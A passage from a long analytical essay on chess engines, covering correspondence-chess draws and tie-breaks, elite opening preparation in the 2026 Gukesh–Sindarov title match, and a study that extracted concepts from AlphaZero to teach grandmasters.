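The 24th final used Sonneborn-Berger to break ties, while the 29th used the Baumbach rule, which ranks the player with more wins first. Suppose two players score nine points from 16 games, one with two wins and no losses and the other with three wins and one loss. Under Baumbach, the second player ranks higher, which gives players a reason to take risks. The rule can't separate tied players who are all unbeaten, because they have the same number of wins. Edwards thought another tie-break proposal at the 2023 congress held "some promise" of encouraging more competitive chess.

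Some national organisers now have rules for complete ties. *Report of the World Tournament Director* (Staroske, 2025) lists a Cuban open that gives the place to the player with the highest starting rating, and English and Italian opens that give it to the player with the lowest. Neither method does much to identify who played better in the tournament.

ICCF also ran an event from 2021 to 2022 in which each player could offer a draw only once every ten moves. Such a limit applies only to draws by agreement, and players who want a draw can usually repeat the position instead. In the 32nd final, players agreed to 77 of the 119 draws, while 25 came from repetition and 17 from tablebase claims.

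The 2025 congress changed the rule on players who die during an event. As the Czech correspondence association SKSCR explains, the remaining games now run out on the clock only if the player had already lost a game on time before the death was recorded, and otherwise adjudicators decide them. This should stop players from winning a point from a level position, but it would not have produced a clear winner in the 33rd final. If adjudicators had called all ten of Dronov's unfinished games drawn, all 17 finalists, including Dronov, would have tied on 8 points.

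Chess960 hasn't solved the problem either, because players can still use engines from the first move. Eight players shared first place in the ninth correspondence Chess960 World Cup, played in 2022 and 2023. In another Chess960 cup final, which ended in June 2026, forfeits on time "significantly disturbed" the results, according to KSzGK's *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final*. The organisers of that final had added a last tie-break in favour of the lower-rated player.

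None of these changes has brought decisive games back to the world championship final. ICCF's *Key Deadlines for the 2026 Congress (Revised)* gave officials and delegates until 1 September 2026 to propose more changes.

### Three explanations for the same score

One explanation for the draws is that the engines choose the moves and the players approve them. Another is that sound play leads to a draw no matter who chooses. A third is that people choose among equally safe moves, so their choices are real but never affect the score.

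The evidence that sound play leads to draws is strong. The Spectator notes that strong engines also draw most of their games against each other, which is why the organisers of the Top Chess Engine Championship start games from unbalanced openings. In the Berlin position from the opening section, Stockfish put the chance of a draw after castling at 98%. At that rate, the probability of 120 draws in a row is 0.98^120, or about 9%. At 99%, it is about 30%. The results of the 33rd final are therefore roughly what we should expect if nobody makes a serious mistake.

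But this explains only why there are so many draws, not how the players avoided mistakes when people without engines did not. The fall in decisive games suggests, as Blass also believes, that nearly all finalists check their moves with an engine and reject those it shows to be losing. A player who uses an engine this way might still propose every move, just as a writer who runs a spelling checker still chooses the words.

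The score can't show whether players are ratifying the engine's moves or choosing among safe ones. If a draw is 99% likely either way, 120 draws are equally likely under both explanations. Even a player with a small edge, who wins 2% of games and never loses, has a 72% chance of drawing all 16 games of a final.

Edwards believes such an edge exists, and he told Carter (2023) in *GM Jon Edwards* that people can still win. But his best example is his game against Osipov, which ended in a draw even though, according to The Spectator, he spent thousands of hours trying to win it.

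Lost games are a biased sample for judging whether engines should choose the moves, because nobody looks for departures from the engine in games that were drawn. In the thread with Blass and Berger, Berger argues that when anything other than a clerical error or a death decides a game, the human is always the problem. He says people try unusual openings, give the engine too little time or lose interest. He may be right about the losses, but they don't show how often players depart from the engine and still draw.

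Results below the top level also show that people still affect the outcome, if only by making mistakes. In the final of the Veterans World Cup 8, where the leading players were rated around 2350 to 2440, the top two finishers each won three of their 14 games, according to the ICCF crosstable. Some of those wins may have been forfeits. But Stockfish is free, so if all players simply relayed a well-run engine's moves, such events should have almost as many draws as the world championship.

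The first moves in the 32nd final are also some evidence that the players make choices. White began with the queen's pawn in 62 games, the king's pawn in 48, a knight in 18 and the c-pawn in eight. The first moves would not have varied this much if every player had used the top choice of the same engine. But different engines or opening databases could also explain the variation, and the first move is where preparation matters most and an engine's evaluations of the main options differ least.

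### Evidence that would separate them

The most useful evidence would come from positions where an engine rates many moves as equal, as in moves 45 to 70 of Edwards's game against Osipov. If Edwards chose freely among 12 moves on each of those 26 turns, he would match his engine's first choice about twice by chance, compared with all 26 times if he relayed his engine's moves.

A researcher wouldn't know exactly which engine, version and search time a player used, so even a player who relayed engine moves wouldn't match the researcher's engine every time. The researcher would first have to measure how often two long searches by different versions agree in these positions. If they agree 40% of the time, a relaying player should match about ten times out of 26, which is still easy to distinguish from two matches. The researcher would also have to leave out obvious moves, because everybody finds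 those.

A low match rate would be evidence against relaying, but it wouldn't show judgment, since a player who picked at random from the 12 moves would also have a low rate. Players could test for judgment by recording their engine's candidate list and their plan before each move and publishing both after the game. Other strong players could then try to predict the moves from the plan. If they did much better than chance, the plan was guiding the choice.

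It is harder to test whether the choice was good, because a finalist's opponent defends too well. One way would be to have engines play the position out several hundred times from the player's move and from the engine's first choice, with only a few seconds a move. If Black lost more often after Edwards's moves than after the engine's, Edwards would have been setting problems that Osipov's engine had time to solve.

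## Who chooses a grandmaster's opening moves?

In correspondence chess, Osipov could use an engine to solve whatever problems Edwards set him. A grandmaster at the board has only memory and a couple of hours, so a move that an engine would answer easily can still win the game. Professionals look for such moves when they prepare and then play them from memory. The player, or someone else, may have chosen the move months before the game.

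Much of the recent evidence comes from the 2026 world championship match in Geneva between the champion, Gukesh Dommaraju of India, and Javokhir Sindarov of Uzbekistan. Rediff's *World Chess Championship* (2026) reports that Sindarov led 5–3 after eight of 14 games, with two wins and six draws.

### From the engine to the board

The New Indian Express' *Gukesh begins specific prep for Sindarov match* (2026) reported that Gukesh was already training for Sindarov six months before the first game, but still had to assemble a team of seconds, the strong players who help with analysis. He had five for his 2024 match, and two of them, Vincent Keymer and Jan-Krzysztof Duda, had since overtaken him in the ratings. The newspaper suggests that such rivals may still agree to help because they get to see how a champion prepares.

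The player and the seconds first pick some openings. For each one, a second has an engine search the important positions, often for hours. The second then follows up the promising moves and saves the results in a file of moves and comments. The player memorises the file. Defector's *Javokhir Sindarov Is Putting The Pressure On Gukesh Dommaraju* (2026) notes that players do this in enormous depth while knowing that most of the lines will never come up. During the game, a player can reply almost at once until the opponent plays something the file doesn't cover.

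Players differ in how much of this they do themselves. Ding Liren, who defended the title against Gukesh in 2024, said he had prepared for only three weeks. His seconds had started earlier, according to *Ding On Rapport And 3 Weeks Of World Championship Prep*, and Ding said he then went to see "the lines he prepared for me", referring to one of them. Hindustan Times' *Ding vs Gukesh* reports that Ding's coach called him lazy because he didn't want to remember much. Gukesh, by contrast, said the match had been the main thing on his mind since he qualified seven months earlier.

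When Ding played one of those lines, a second had probably proposed the moves and an engine had evaluated them. Ding had the final say, both when he accepted the line and when he played it. He may also have evaluated the line independently in between, but the moves alone wouldn't show whether he had.

The engine has the most influence when the team is judging whether a sharp line works. If it finds that the line loses by force on move 18, the team drops the line or looks for an earlier improvement, whatever the grandmasters think of the position. People choose which openings to analyze with the engine and how much risk to take, and they judge what the opponent is unlikely to remember.

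### A rook for a knight on move 13

Sindarov won the fifth game in Geneva and had Black in the sixth. A player who is a point ahead usually chooses something solid, such as the Petroff Defence. Sindarov said afterwards that his team thought Gukesh's team would expect that. The New Indian Express' *World Chess Championship* reports that they so picked the Hyperaccelerated Dragon, a sharp form of the Sicilian Defence that begins 1.e4 c5 2.Nf3 g6. They could use an engine to check whether 2...g6 was playable, but they had to guess what the other team was thinking.

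Gukesh could have answered quietly but chose one of the most dangerous continuations, a decision Hindustan Times' *World Chess Championship* compares to walking into an ambush. By move 11, Gukesh had used almost half an hour and Sindarov less than two minutes, according to Xicoténcatl's *El dragón hiper acelerado De Sindárov arroja fuego Y calcina a Gukesh*. A gap that large is good evidence that Sindarov was playing from memory.

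Sindarov gave up a rook for a knight with 13...Rxf3. The knight had been holding back Black's centre pawns, and removing it helped Black's bishop attack the side of the board where White's king stood. Hindustan Times' *All about Sindarov’s stunning rook sacrifice against Gukesh* reports that the move was among Stockfish's suggestions and that Gukesh said he had missed it.

Reports conflict on whether Sindarov had prepared the sacrifice. The New Indian Express says he had. Hindustan Times says he thought for nearly 12 minutes before playing it, and Sindarov said he spent considerable time working out whether it was justified. Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, still suspected it was preparation. He recalled a game from his 2021 title match in which he used 45 to 50 minutes even though he had prepared all his moves. He had been looking for improvements, and perhaps also letting his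 opponent believe he was no longer playing prepared moves.

Sindarov had one hour and 58 minutes left at move 11. Tiền Phong's *Tranh ngôi Vua cờ thế giới 2026* (2026) reports that he had about one hour and 11 minutes left after move 15, so he spent about 47 minutes on five moves. He may have been working the moves out, but Carlsen says he himself spent about as long on moves he already knew. Slow play is therefore poor evidence that a player hasn't prepared, although fast play is good evidence that he has.

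Odd-looking moves are no better as a guide. In the second game of the 2024 match, Ding played 14.Rdc1, which moved a rook off an open file for no apparent reason. FIDE's *Gukesh* (2024) reports that the commentator, grandmaster David Howell, was sure Ding was still playing moves he had prepared. Grandmasters now expect engines to suggest strange moves, so the inference makes sense, but a person can also think of a strange move at the board.

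Even if Sindarov had seen 13...Rxf3 at home, he would still have had to decide whether to play it. Shahade (2026), in *The Masterpiece and the Mistake*, writes that the sacrifice gave Black wonderful play but wasn't winning, so Sindarov had to choose whether he wanted that kind of position with a one-point lead. On move 19 he could have repeated moves for a draw, but he played on because Gukesh was short of time. According to Tiền Phong, he said that he might have taken the draw if Gukesh had had more time. Stockfish's evaluation doesn't account for the opponent's clock. Gukesh went wrong with 23.Qg4, when he had about nine minutes for his next 17 moves, and resigned after move 25.

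### Playing the second-best move on purpose

An engine's evaluation is based on both sides playing the best moves the search found. In the Berlin position from the opening section, Stockfish gave White an expected score of 0.509 after castling and 0.505 after 4.d3. Suppose that an opponent who hasn't prepared for 4.d3 would, on average, give White another 0.05 points. Then 4.d3 is the better choice if the chance of meeting an unprepared opponent is above 8%, because 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.004, the difference between the two scores. The engine doesn't estimate that chance or the 0.05, so the player has to estimate both from the opponent's old games, habits and state of mind.

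The same reasoning can justify an objectively weak move. Lappo, Rosenberg and Feldman (2023) point out in *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess* that some moves are weak only if the opponent finds the single good reply. Such a move can be very effective against an opponent who is unprepared or short of time.

Ding made this kind of choice in the first game of the 2024 match, when he answered 1.e4 with the French Defence, which is rare in title matches. Hindustan Times' *World Chess* reports that he thought Gukesh might be nervous in his first championship game and so wanted to play "something unusual". Gukesh knew the line, while Ding thought for 27 minutes on move 7 and fell about 50 minutes behind on the clock. But Ding's tenth move took Gukesh out of his preparation, according to ChessBase's *World Championship Game 1*, and Ding won.

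Gukesh tried several surprises of his own in Geneva. In the first game he defended with the Berlin, which he had played only three times before (ETV Bharat, *World Chess Championship*, 2026). Two days later he played it again, this time choosing a line that had been popular mainly in the 1980s and 1990s. He said he knew a 1988 game in which former world champion Boris Spassky had used it. Sindarov admitted that his team had checked Gukesh's fifth move, "but not that deep" (Asianet Newsable, *World Chess Championship Game 3 Ends In Draw After Gukesh Surprises*, 2026). Gukesh had found a real gap in Sindarov's preparation, though Sindarov still drew.

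The surprise in the eighth game was less effective. Gukesh began with 1.c4 c5 2.b3, a line that neither player had used before. Hindustan Times' *Quick Game 8 draw leaves Gukesh with a mountain to climb* reports that Sindarov admitted being surprised. But he exchanged a bishop for a knight on move 5 and soon had an equal game. On move 10 Gukesh played d4. The computer rated castling or f4 higher, according to Asianet Newsable's *World Chess Championship Game 8 Ends in Draw as Gukesh Maintains Gap*. Gukesh said he had miscalculated something in the opening, so 10.d4 may have been a mistake rather than another deliberate second-best move. The moves alone don't show whether a player deviated from the computer's choice on purpose.

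A team can't easily use an engine to find out which opening will cause the most trouble either. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) describes 17,400 games in which Stockfish played itself at three reduced strengths. Each game began with one of ten first moves for White or one of ten replies to 1.e4. The top-scoring opening changed with the strength setting, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Each opening had 290 games at each setting, so its score could easily be off by up to six percentage points. More games would reduce that error, but a weakened engine makes different mistakes from a human, and a team preparing for Gukesh wants to predict his mistakes.

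### Three openings that changed

Engines have also changed which openings players consider good, although it is often hard to separate the engine's influence from that of famous players.

| Opening | Older view | Engine's verdict | What players did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caro-Kann, 3.exd5 | A normal choice for White | 3.e5 gives better winning chances | Played it less and less |
| Najdorf, 6.h3 | A slow move with an edge pawn | Engines often suggest such pawn moves | Leading players took it up, and others followed |
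| Berlin Defence | Out of fashion | Almost always a draw | Made it the main drawing weapon after 2000 |

In the Caro-Kann Defence, 1.e4 c6 2.d4 d5, White can exchange pawns with 3.exd5 or advance with 3.e5. Lappo and colleagues report that the exchange became steadily less common, and they cite a 2021 opening book for the engine evaluation that it lets Black equalise. White gives up the hope of an advantage by exchanging but doesn't lose, whereas deep computer analysis has refuted some other once-popular moves.

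The Najdorf is a form of the Sicilian in which Black's fifth move is a small pawn move, 5...a6. White's reply 6.h3, another small pawn move, goes against the usual advice to develop pieces quickly. Yet its use has grown fast in recent years, while the more aggressive 6.f4 has nearly disappeared. Strong engines suggest edge-pawn moves like this in many positions. Lappo and colleagues think that top players, who often have teams to analyse engine suggestions, adopted 6.h3 first and that everyone else copied them.

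Engines had less to do with the Berlin's comeback. Vladimir Kramnik revived it for his 2000 title match against Kasparov, drew all four games in which he used it, and took the title. Engines did not overtake the best humans until several years later. Stockfish's figure of 98% draws after castling supports Kramnik's judgement, but the chess world had accepted that judgement long before. Defector gives a similar account of the London System, which players used to regard as a harmless opening for club players. Kramnik and Carlsen concluded at a training camp in 2015 that it was good enough for elite chess. They probably had engines running, as any professionals would by then, so the credit is harder to assign.

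### How openings spread

Lappo and colleagues based their conclusions on about 3.4 million games played between 1971 and 2019 by people rated 2000 or higher. They started from a model in which players copy at random from the previous year's games, then looked for departures from it. If *x*ᵢ is the number of games with move *i* this year, then

expected share of move *i* next year = *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ / (*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …)

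where *w*ᵢ is the move's weight. With equal weights, every move should keep its share. Suppose players chose move A in 80 games and B in 20. If B has a weight of 1.5 and A a weight of 1, B's expected share next year is 30/(80 + 30), or 27%. The weight can depend on how common the move already is, how well it scores, how well it scores for the 50 highest-rated players, and how often those players choose it.

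The weight for 3.exd5 in the Caro-Kann followed the results of players in general, who had been losing with it, while the weight for 6.h3 followed the results of the top 50. Black's two main replies to 1.d4 instead became less popular when they were common and more popular when they were rare, by up to 1.9 percentage points a year. Players would produce this pattern if they wanted to avoid moves everybody has prepared for, or if they got bored with common moves.

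The model contains no engine evaluations, so it can't show that engines caused any of these changes. The researchers took that explanation from chess books and concentrated on the effects that chess history could explain, so the data may be messier than their account suggests. If they are right about 6.h3, many players adopted an engine's idea without consulting the engine, because a grandmaster had already played it.

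The size of the year-to-year swings gives a rough idea of how many games players pay attention to. The swings were as large as they would be if players had sampled 22% of the previous year's games after 1.d4, 30% in the Caro-Kann and 45% in the Najdorf. Specialists probably follow more of the games in their own narrow line, though nobody surveyed them.

In an older study, *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, Chassy and Gobet (2011) measured how long players stay with known opening moves. They compared 76,562 games from 2008, between players rated 1600 to 2399, with a commercial program's tree of known opening moves. In each game, they found the first player to leave the tree and assumed that this player knew all the moves up to that point. For example, if White answers 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 with 3.a4, which is not in the tree, White gets credit for knowing the first four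 half-moves.

Stronger players stayed in the tree for longer. From this and an estimate of how many different moves masters play in each position, Chassy and Gobet calculated that a master, rated 2200 to 2399, has memorised about 100,000 opening moves. Masters evidently know far more than the named lines. *Slow structures, fast degrees of freedom, and the morphology of chess openings* (2026) analyses an open catalogue of 3,810 named variations, and 1,749 of those share just 682 different sequences for the first ten half-moves.

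The method assumes that players leave the tree when their knowledge runs out. Chassy and Gobet recognise that players also leave it deliberately by playing a novelty, and that they can't always tell which has happened. If Gukesh's 2.b3 had been a new move, he would have counted as knowing two half-moves of opening theory. The more often players deviate on purpose, the more the method underestimates what they know. The games also predate today's engines and include no elite players, so current grandmasters could well remember much more.

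### Have memorised lines replaced judgement?

Sindarov's results in 2026 could support the view that they have. He won the Candidates Tournament, which selects the World Championship challenger, with six wins and no losses. Vaibhav Suri, who helped one of Sindarov's rivals prepare, said in The New Indian Express's *Main theme of World Championship* that Sindarov had reached winning positions out of the opening, including one against Nakamura. Defector's *It's Time To Find Out If Gukesh Dommaraju Is Still A Champion* (2026) adds that he caught Fabiano Caruana, who played Carlsen for the title in 2018, in an opening sideline. If a player is already winning when the prepared moves run out, the opponent's judgement may never come into play.

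Defector argues that preparing for a title match takes creativity and planning, not just memory as "the haters" claim, and that players have to understand why their prepared moves are good. That understanding matters most when the opponent plays a move outside the preparation, as Ding did on move 10 of his French Defense against Gukesh. Gukesh lost that game despite having played fast and built a large lead on the clock.

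Some experimental evidence supports this. Chassy and Gobet describe a study by Bilalić and colleagues in which players solved problems from openings they specialised in and from openings they didn't play. They did better in their own openings by about one standard deviation in skill, or some 200 rating points. The problems required more than remembering moves, so studying an opening had evidently also improved the players' judgement of the positions it leads to.

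Only one of Sindarov's two wins in Geneva came from the opening. In the other, Gukesh offered a queen exchange on move 31 that led to a lost endgame, as Shahade explains. Carlsen's coach, Peter Heine Nielsen, told Hindustan Times that Gukesh had to decide whether he wanted preparation to be a decisive factor in the remaining games or to minimise its role. That is also a choice about openings, and a player who trusts his middlegame can be right to pick an opening that looks harmless.

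Chess960 would take the decision away from both players, because its 960 shuffled starting positions are too many to prepare in depth. Carlsen, its best-known supporter, likes it because players have to think for themselves from the first move. He gave up the classical title rather than defend it, and in February 2026 he beat Caruana 2½–1½ in Weissenhaus, Germany, to win the official Chess960 championship, which FIDE calls Freestyle. *Magnus Carlsen wins 2026 FIDE Freestyle World Championship* (Behrend, 2026) describes it as the first FIDE-recognised championship of its kind. It was the first under the Freestyle name, but ChessBase's *Carlsen's 21st official world title* (2026) calls it a return, since Carlsen had failed to win the same game's World Fischer Random Championship in 2019 and 2022.

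Players ran into problems that preparation normally prevents. In his second game against Nodirbek Abdusattorov, Keymer soon found that he couldn't castle, and he lost in 24 moves. Sindarov, whose openings had worked well elsewhere, finished eighth. But the finalists were the world's number one and number three in ordinary chess. If classical results depended mainly on memorised engine lines, removing those lines should have changed the top placings more. One event with short matches can't settle the question, and a better test would compare the same players' ratings in both forms over several hundred games.

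Preparation still matters enough for the classical world title that Gukesh skipped a Chess960 event in Las Vegas to work on his match with Sindarov, according to Business Standard's *Gukesh vs Sindarov World Chess Championship 2026* (2026).

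## Do players who learn from engines judge for themselves?

Once the prepared moves run out, a grandmaster has to judge positions alone, and in Chess960 that starts with the first move. But most professionals have spent years comparing their ideas with an engine's evaluations, and that training may affect which moves look attractive to them. So a player could choose an engine-like move in a position nobody has analysed. The choice might come from a remembered answer that happens to fit, or from a way of judging positions that the player has made their own.

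### AlphaZero's style

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In their 2019 book *Game Changer*, the grandmaster Matthew Sadler and his co-author Natasha Regan described how it often advanced a rook's pawn, at the edge of the board, early in the game. It also gave up material for pieces that stayed active, and put king safety ahead of the number of pawns. Magnus Carlsen said the same year that AlphaZero had influenced his play.

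Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, print a line that AlphaZero calculated in a middlegame with White's king on b1. These are White's main moves:

| Move | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| 21.Qd2 | Keeps a black knight out of e4, guards f4 and supports a later b4 |
| 22.h5 and 23.Rh3 | Offer the rook's pawn, which Black takes, and bring the rook to the third rank |
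| 26.b4 | Gives up the pawn in front of White's own king |
| 28.f5 | Gives up a third pawn |
| 30.Nxd5 | Gives up a knight |
| 31.Ra3 | Moves the rook from h3 across the whole board |

After 32.Bxa6 White has lost three pawns and a knight and has captured only on d5 and a6. But White's queen, rook and bishop are active on the a- and b-files, and Schut and colleagues consider White better. The line includes a rook-pawn advance and a sacrifice of material for activity, but it breaks any simple rule about king safety. A player who had memorised "king safety before pawns" would probably reject 26.b4.

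Carlsen's remark is weak evidence that AlphaZero changed how people play, because he can't know how he would have played without it. Databases contain more than enough elite games for a researcher to count rook-pawn advances before and after AlphaZero. But many early rook-pawn moves are opening moves that players can copy from memory, as they probably did with 6.h3 in the Najdorf. The count would have to start where preparation ends, and outsiders can rarely tell where that is.

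### Does engine training make people better, or more alike?

The best large-scale evidence comes from chess computers much weaker than today's engines. They went on sale in Western Europe in 1977 but were practically unobtainable in the Soviet Union until 1989. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI*, treated this delay as a natural experiment. They followed about 20,000 players from the two regions through more than 500,000 tournament games between 1970 and 2000. Western players pulled ahead while only they had the machines, and the difference faded once Soviet players could get them too.

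Access to chess computers raised a player's rating by about 11 points on average. Under the Elo formula, a player who gains 11 points should score 1.6 more points over 100 games against a formerly equal opponent. The average includes people who never used a chess computer, because the researchers knew only which region each player lived in. If a quarter of Western players trained with one and the others gained nothing, the users gained about 44 points on average.

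Gaessler and Piezunka also used Stockfish to check 21 million moves. Players with access to computers made slightly smaller errors, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. The study's evidence that these players got better results is therefore stronger than its evidence that they made better moves.

Three further findings suggest that the gain did come from training with computers:

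- Only players weaker than the best machine on sale benefited.
- Players in countries with few tournaments benefited more, presumably because they had fewer people to practise against.
- Moves improved more in games with White. People usually took White against the early machines, which always opened the same way when they had White themselves. This difference could be due to chance.

Nobody had a computer at the board in these tournaments, so the players had learned something they could use alone. But they had learned it by playing against computers, and someone who lost to a chess computer in 1983 had to work out why. A player today can see the evaluation drop after a bad move and read the better move next to it, which makes it easier to remember the right move without understanding it.

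However, players with access to computers were less successful at turning an opponent's blunder into a win. Gaessler and Piezunka attribute this to practising against machines that don't get tired and rarely make careless mistakes.

Whether engines make players more alike depends on whether we compare their strength or their style. Among players active throughout the 1980s, the spread of ratings widened less in the West than in the Soviet Union, as we'd expect if weaker players gained the most. On style, the seminar abstract *Where AI Is A Game Changer*, which appears to describe an earlier version of the study, reports that players with computers used more diverse moves and tried new strategies in important games, but gives no figures.

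*Mixture of Masters* (2026) describes a widespread belief that engines are making players "universal". In its survey on chess style, 70% of respondents thought that style would lose its meaning if someone solved chess completely, though all of them agreed that surprise still matters between people. The survey measured what people believe about style, and we'd need to examine the moves themselves to check those beliefs.

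*AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (2025) offers one way to test whether engine training makes people play more like engines. It measures "tension", based on the interactions between pieces on the board, and finds that engines keep more of it than people of matched skill do. Tension rises with a person's rating and with Stockfish's search depth. If engine training does have this effect, tension should have risen over the years among players of the same rating. The study doesn't test this, because it compares people with engines rather than earlier players with later ones.

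Schut and colleagues' main example of knowledge that only a machine had is from Go. It is move 37 in the program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study that found human Go players had improved since that game, partly by breaking away from traditional strategies. But Go players can memorise a program's moves too, so this doesn't settle whether their judgement improved.

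### Extracting an idea from AlphaZero

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, first published as a preprint in 2023, Schut and colleagues tried to teach people the judgement directly. They had to find ideas inside AlphaZero without assuming that the ideas matched human chess terms.

AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into thousands of numbers, called activations. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a list of weights, one for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

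To find the weights, they used AlphaZero's search. From a given position, they took the line that AlphaZero chose and a worse line that it had also examined. They then looked for weights that favour the chosen line at every step *t*:

minimise ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ for every *t*

Here *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the activations along the chosen line and the worse line. ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the weights, ignoring minus signs, and keeping it small leaves most weights at zero. Suppose there are three activations, with values (3, 5, 1) on the chosen line and (3, 2, 4) on the worse one. The weights (0, 1, 0) give scores of 5 and 2, so the second activation is enough to tell the lines apart. (Setting all the weights to zero would also satisfy the formula as written, so a working version has to demand some minimum gap.)

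They repeated the comparison with several worse lines, including some that branched off from the chosen line a move or more later, so that the weights were less likely to fit by accident. For ideas about avoiding something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality. They also focused on positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves, because those positions were likely to involve something the program had learned late in training.

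The researchers used an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero as a student to filter out concepts that were useless for teaching, which removed 97.6% of them. For each concept, they collected more positions in which the same weights favoured AlphaZero's line. They chose a student that agreed with the final version's move in fewer than a fifth of these positions, trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. The same student learned considerably less when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games as a control.

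The researchers used a second filter to find ideas missing from human play. They tried to reconstruct each concept's weights from patterns in AlphaZero's games, and then from patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer fit, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

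A concept can pass the second filter even if a human has already had the idea. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that their concepts resemble familiar ones, such as sacrifices and long-term weaknesses. They think the new part is how AlphaZero combines these and in which positions it applies them.

### Four grandmasters

The human students were four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts. In the first phase, they solved four puzzles per concept. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and the continuations it had calculated. In the third, they solved new puzzles from the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

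One puzzle from the study shows how hard this was. White's queen and rooks are lined up against a weakened king on f8, and most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with the rook. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to c1 and regroups on the other side of the board. This is slow and gives Black time to respond, but according to Schut and colleagues, it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

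| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 |

(The published table gives the fourth grandmaster +6, which would be right if the last score were out of 16.)

All four grandmasters improved, but the first accounts for five of the 11 extra solutions. The combined success rate of the other three rose from 33% to 49%, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in seven.

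Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that standard error seems inconsistent with their other figures. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, and a spread like that implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would then be less than three standard errors above zero instead of seven, which is much weaker evidence, though luck alone remains an unlikely explanation.

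The bigger problem is that the study had no control group. The grandmasters might have improved because the second set of puzzles was easier, because they had got used to the format, or because they had learned only that these puzzles have strange answers. Schut and colleagues accept that such priming could explain part of the gain, but argue that players at this level already look for non-obvious moves.

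The student program had a control that the human students didn't. Researchers could add one by showing some grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles before the final test. If those players improved just as much, the particular concepts would not explain the improvement. Schut and colleagues have published all the puzzles, so another group could try this, although it would need to recruit more grandmasters.

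### Applying an idea and knowing when it fails

Ciancarini and Pareschi treat the experiment as a case in which the machine helps build a player's competence beforehand and the player then decides without it. They count the improvement as augmentation rather than synergy because the outcome is how much a person has learned, and AlphaZero has no natural score of its own on that measure. For our question, the kind of competence the grandmasters acquired matters more. A learned preference works as a player's own judgement if the player can apply it to new positions and recognise where it fails, but not if the player can only recall it.

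The study gives some evidence for the first half. The final puzzles were new, so the grandmasters couldn't answer them by remembering AlphaZero's solutions. If the gain isn't priming, they applied something they had learned from the earlier puzzles to the new ones.

The study didn't test whether the grandmasters could tell when not to apply an idea. Every puzzle in the final phase came from a concept the grandmaster had just studied, so applying it was never a mistake. Another of the study's puzzles shows why this matters. The grandmaster developed the bishop with 9.Be3, but AlphaZero played 9.Bg5 first and, after 9...h6, retreated with 10.Be3. This reaches the same position with Black to move, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

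That small difference determines whether a queen sacrifice works. After 10...O-O 11.Nxd4 exd4 12.Qxd4 Ng4 13.hxg4 Bxd4 14.Bxd4, White has given up the queen, worth nine points on the usual scale, for a bishop and a knight, together worth six. White is better if Black's pawn is on h6, because the king is vulnerable, but lost if the pawn is on h7. A player who had only picked up a taste for active pieces would sacrifice the queen in both positions, while a player who understood the idea would do so only with the pawn on h6. The grandmaster who studied this concept improved from zero out of four to two out of four, which is consistent with either kind of player. A final test that mixed both kinds of position would have shown which kind he was.

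The grandmasters' comments suggest that they understood AlphaZero's moves, at least after seeing them. One of them gave the reasons for 21.Qd2 listed in the table of White's moves above, and called the b4 advance that follows "not natural". Another player can check those reasons on the board. But explaining a move that AlphaZero has already shown is easier than finding the next one.

Part of knowing when an idea fails is knowing whether you can carry it out. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) finds that the lines an engine recommends often require a precise series of best moves that most players couldn't follow. After 26.b4, a player who missed 30.Nxd5 might be left two or three pawns down with an exposed king. Someone who recognises this and chooses a simpler move has understood AlphaZero's idea better than someone who copies it.

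A player's preference may pass both halves of the test and still include an engine's mistakes if the player's taste comes from that engine alone. In 2025 Stockfish misjudged a fortress against Leela, and a player who had learned to judge blocked positions from Stockfish's evaluations might misjudge it the same way. Such a player can judge positions without an engine but would have trouble correcting judgments that the engine got wrong. The players who trained with early chess computers had a similar weakness in punishing blunders.

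However, people have always learned their taste from somewhere. Ciancarini and Pareschi recall that Aron Nimzowitsch's writings of the 1920s gave players terms such as "blockade" and "outpost". Few people would say that a grandmaster who blockades a pawn today is just copying Nimzowitsch. A player who agrees with an engine isn't always copying it either. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human concepts can be found in the network of a program trained without human games, so people and machines can arrive at the same idea separately.

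Nimzowitsch gave reasons that a reader could argue with, whereas the grandmasters had only AlphaZero's moves and had to work out the reasons themselves. This makes it easier to absorb a preference without noticing its limits. But a player who does work out the reasons has done more of the thinking than Nimzowitsch's readers had to.

Researchers could test how much players' taste depends on the engine they learn from by training one group on AlphaZero's solutions and another on Stockfish's, then giving both groups new positions where the two engines disagree. If each group preferred its own engine's moves, its taste would still be largely the engine's. The players could then analyse the disputed positions by hand. Those who changed their minds where their engine was wrong, but not where it was right, would be judging for themselves, regardless of where their taste came from.

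## Can a player tell when the engine's advice is wrong?

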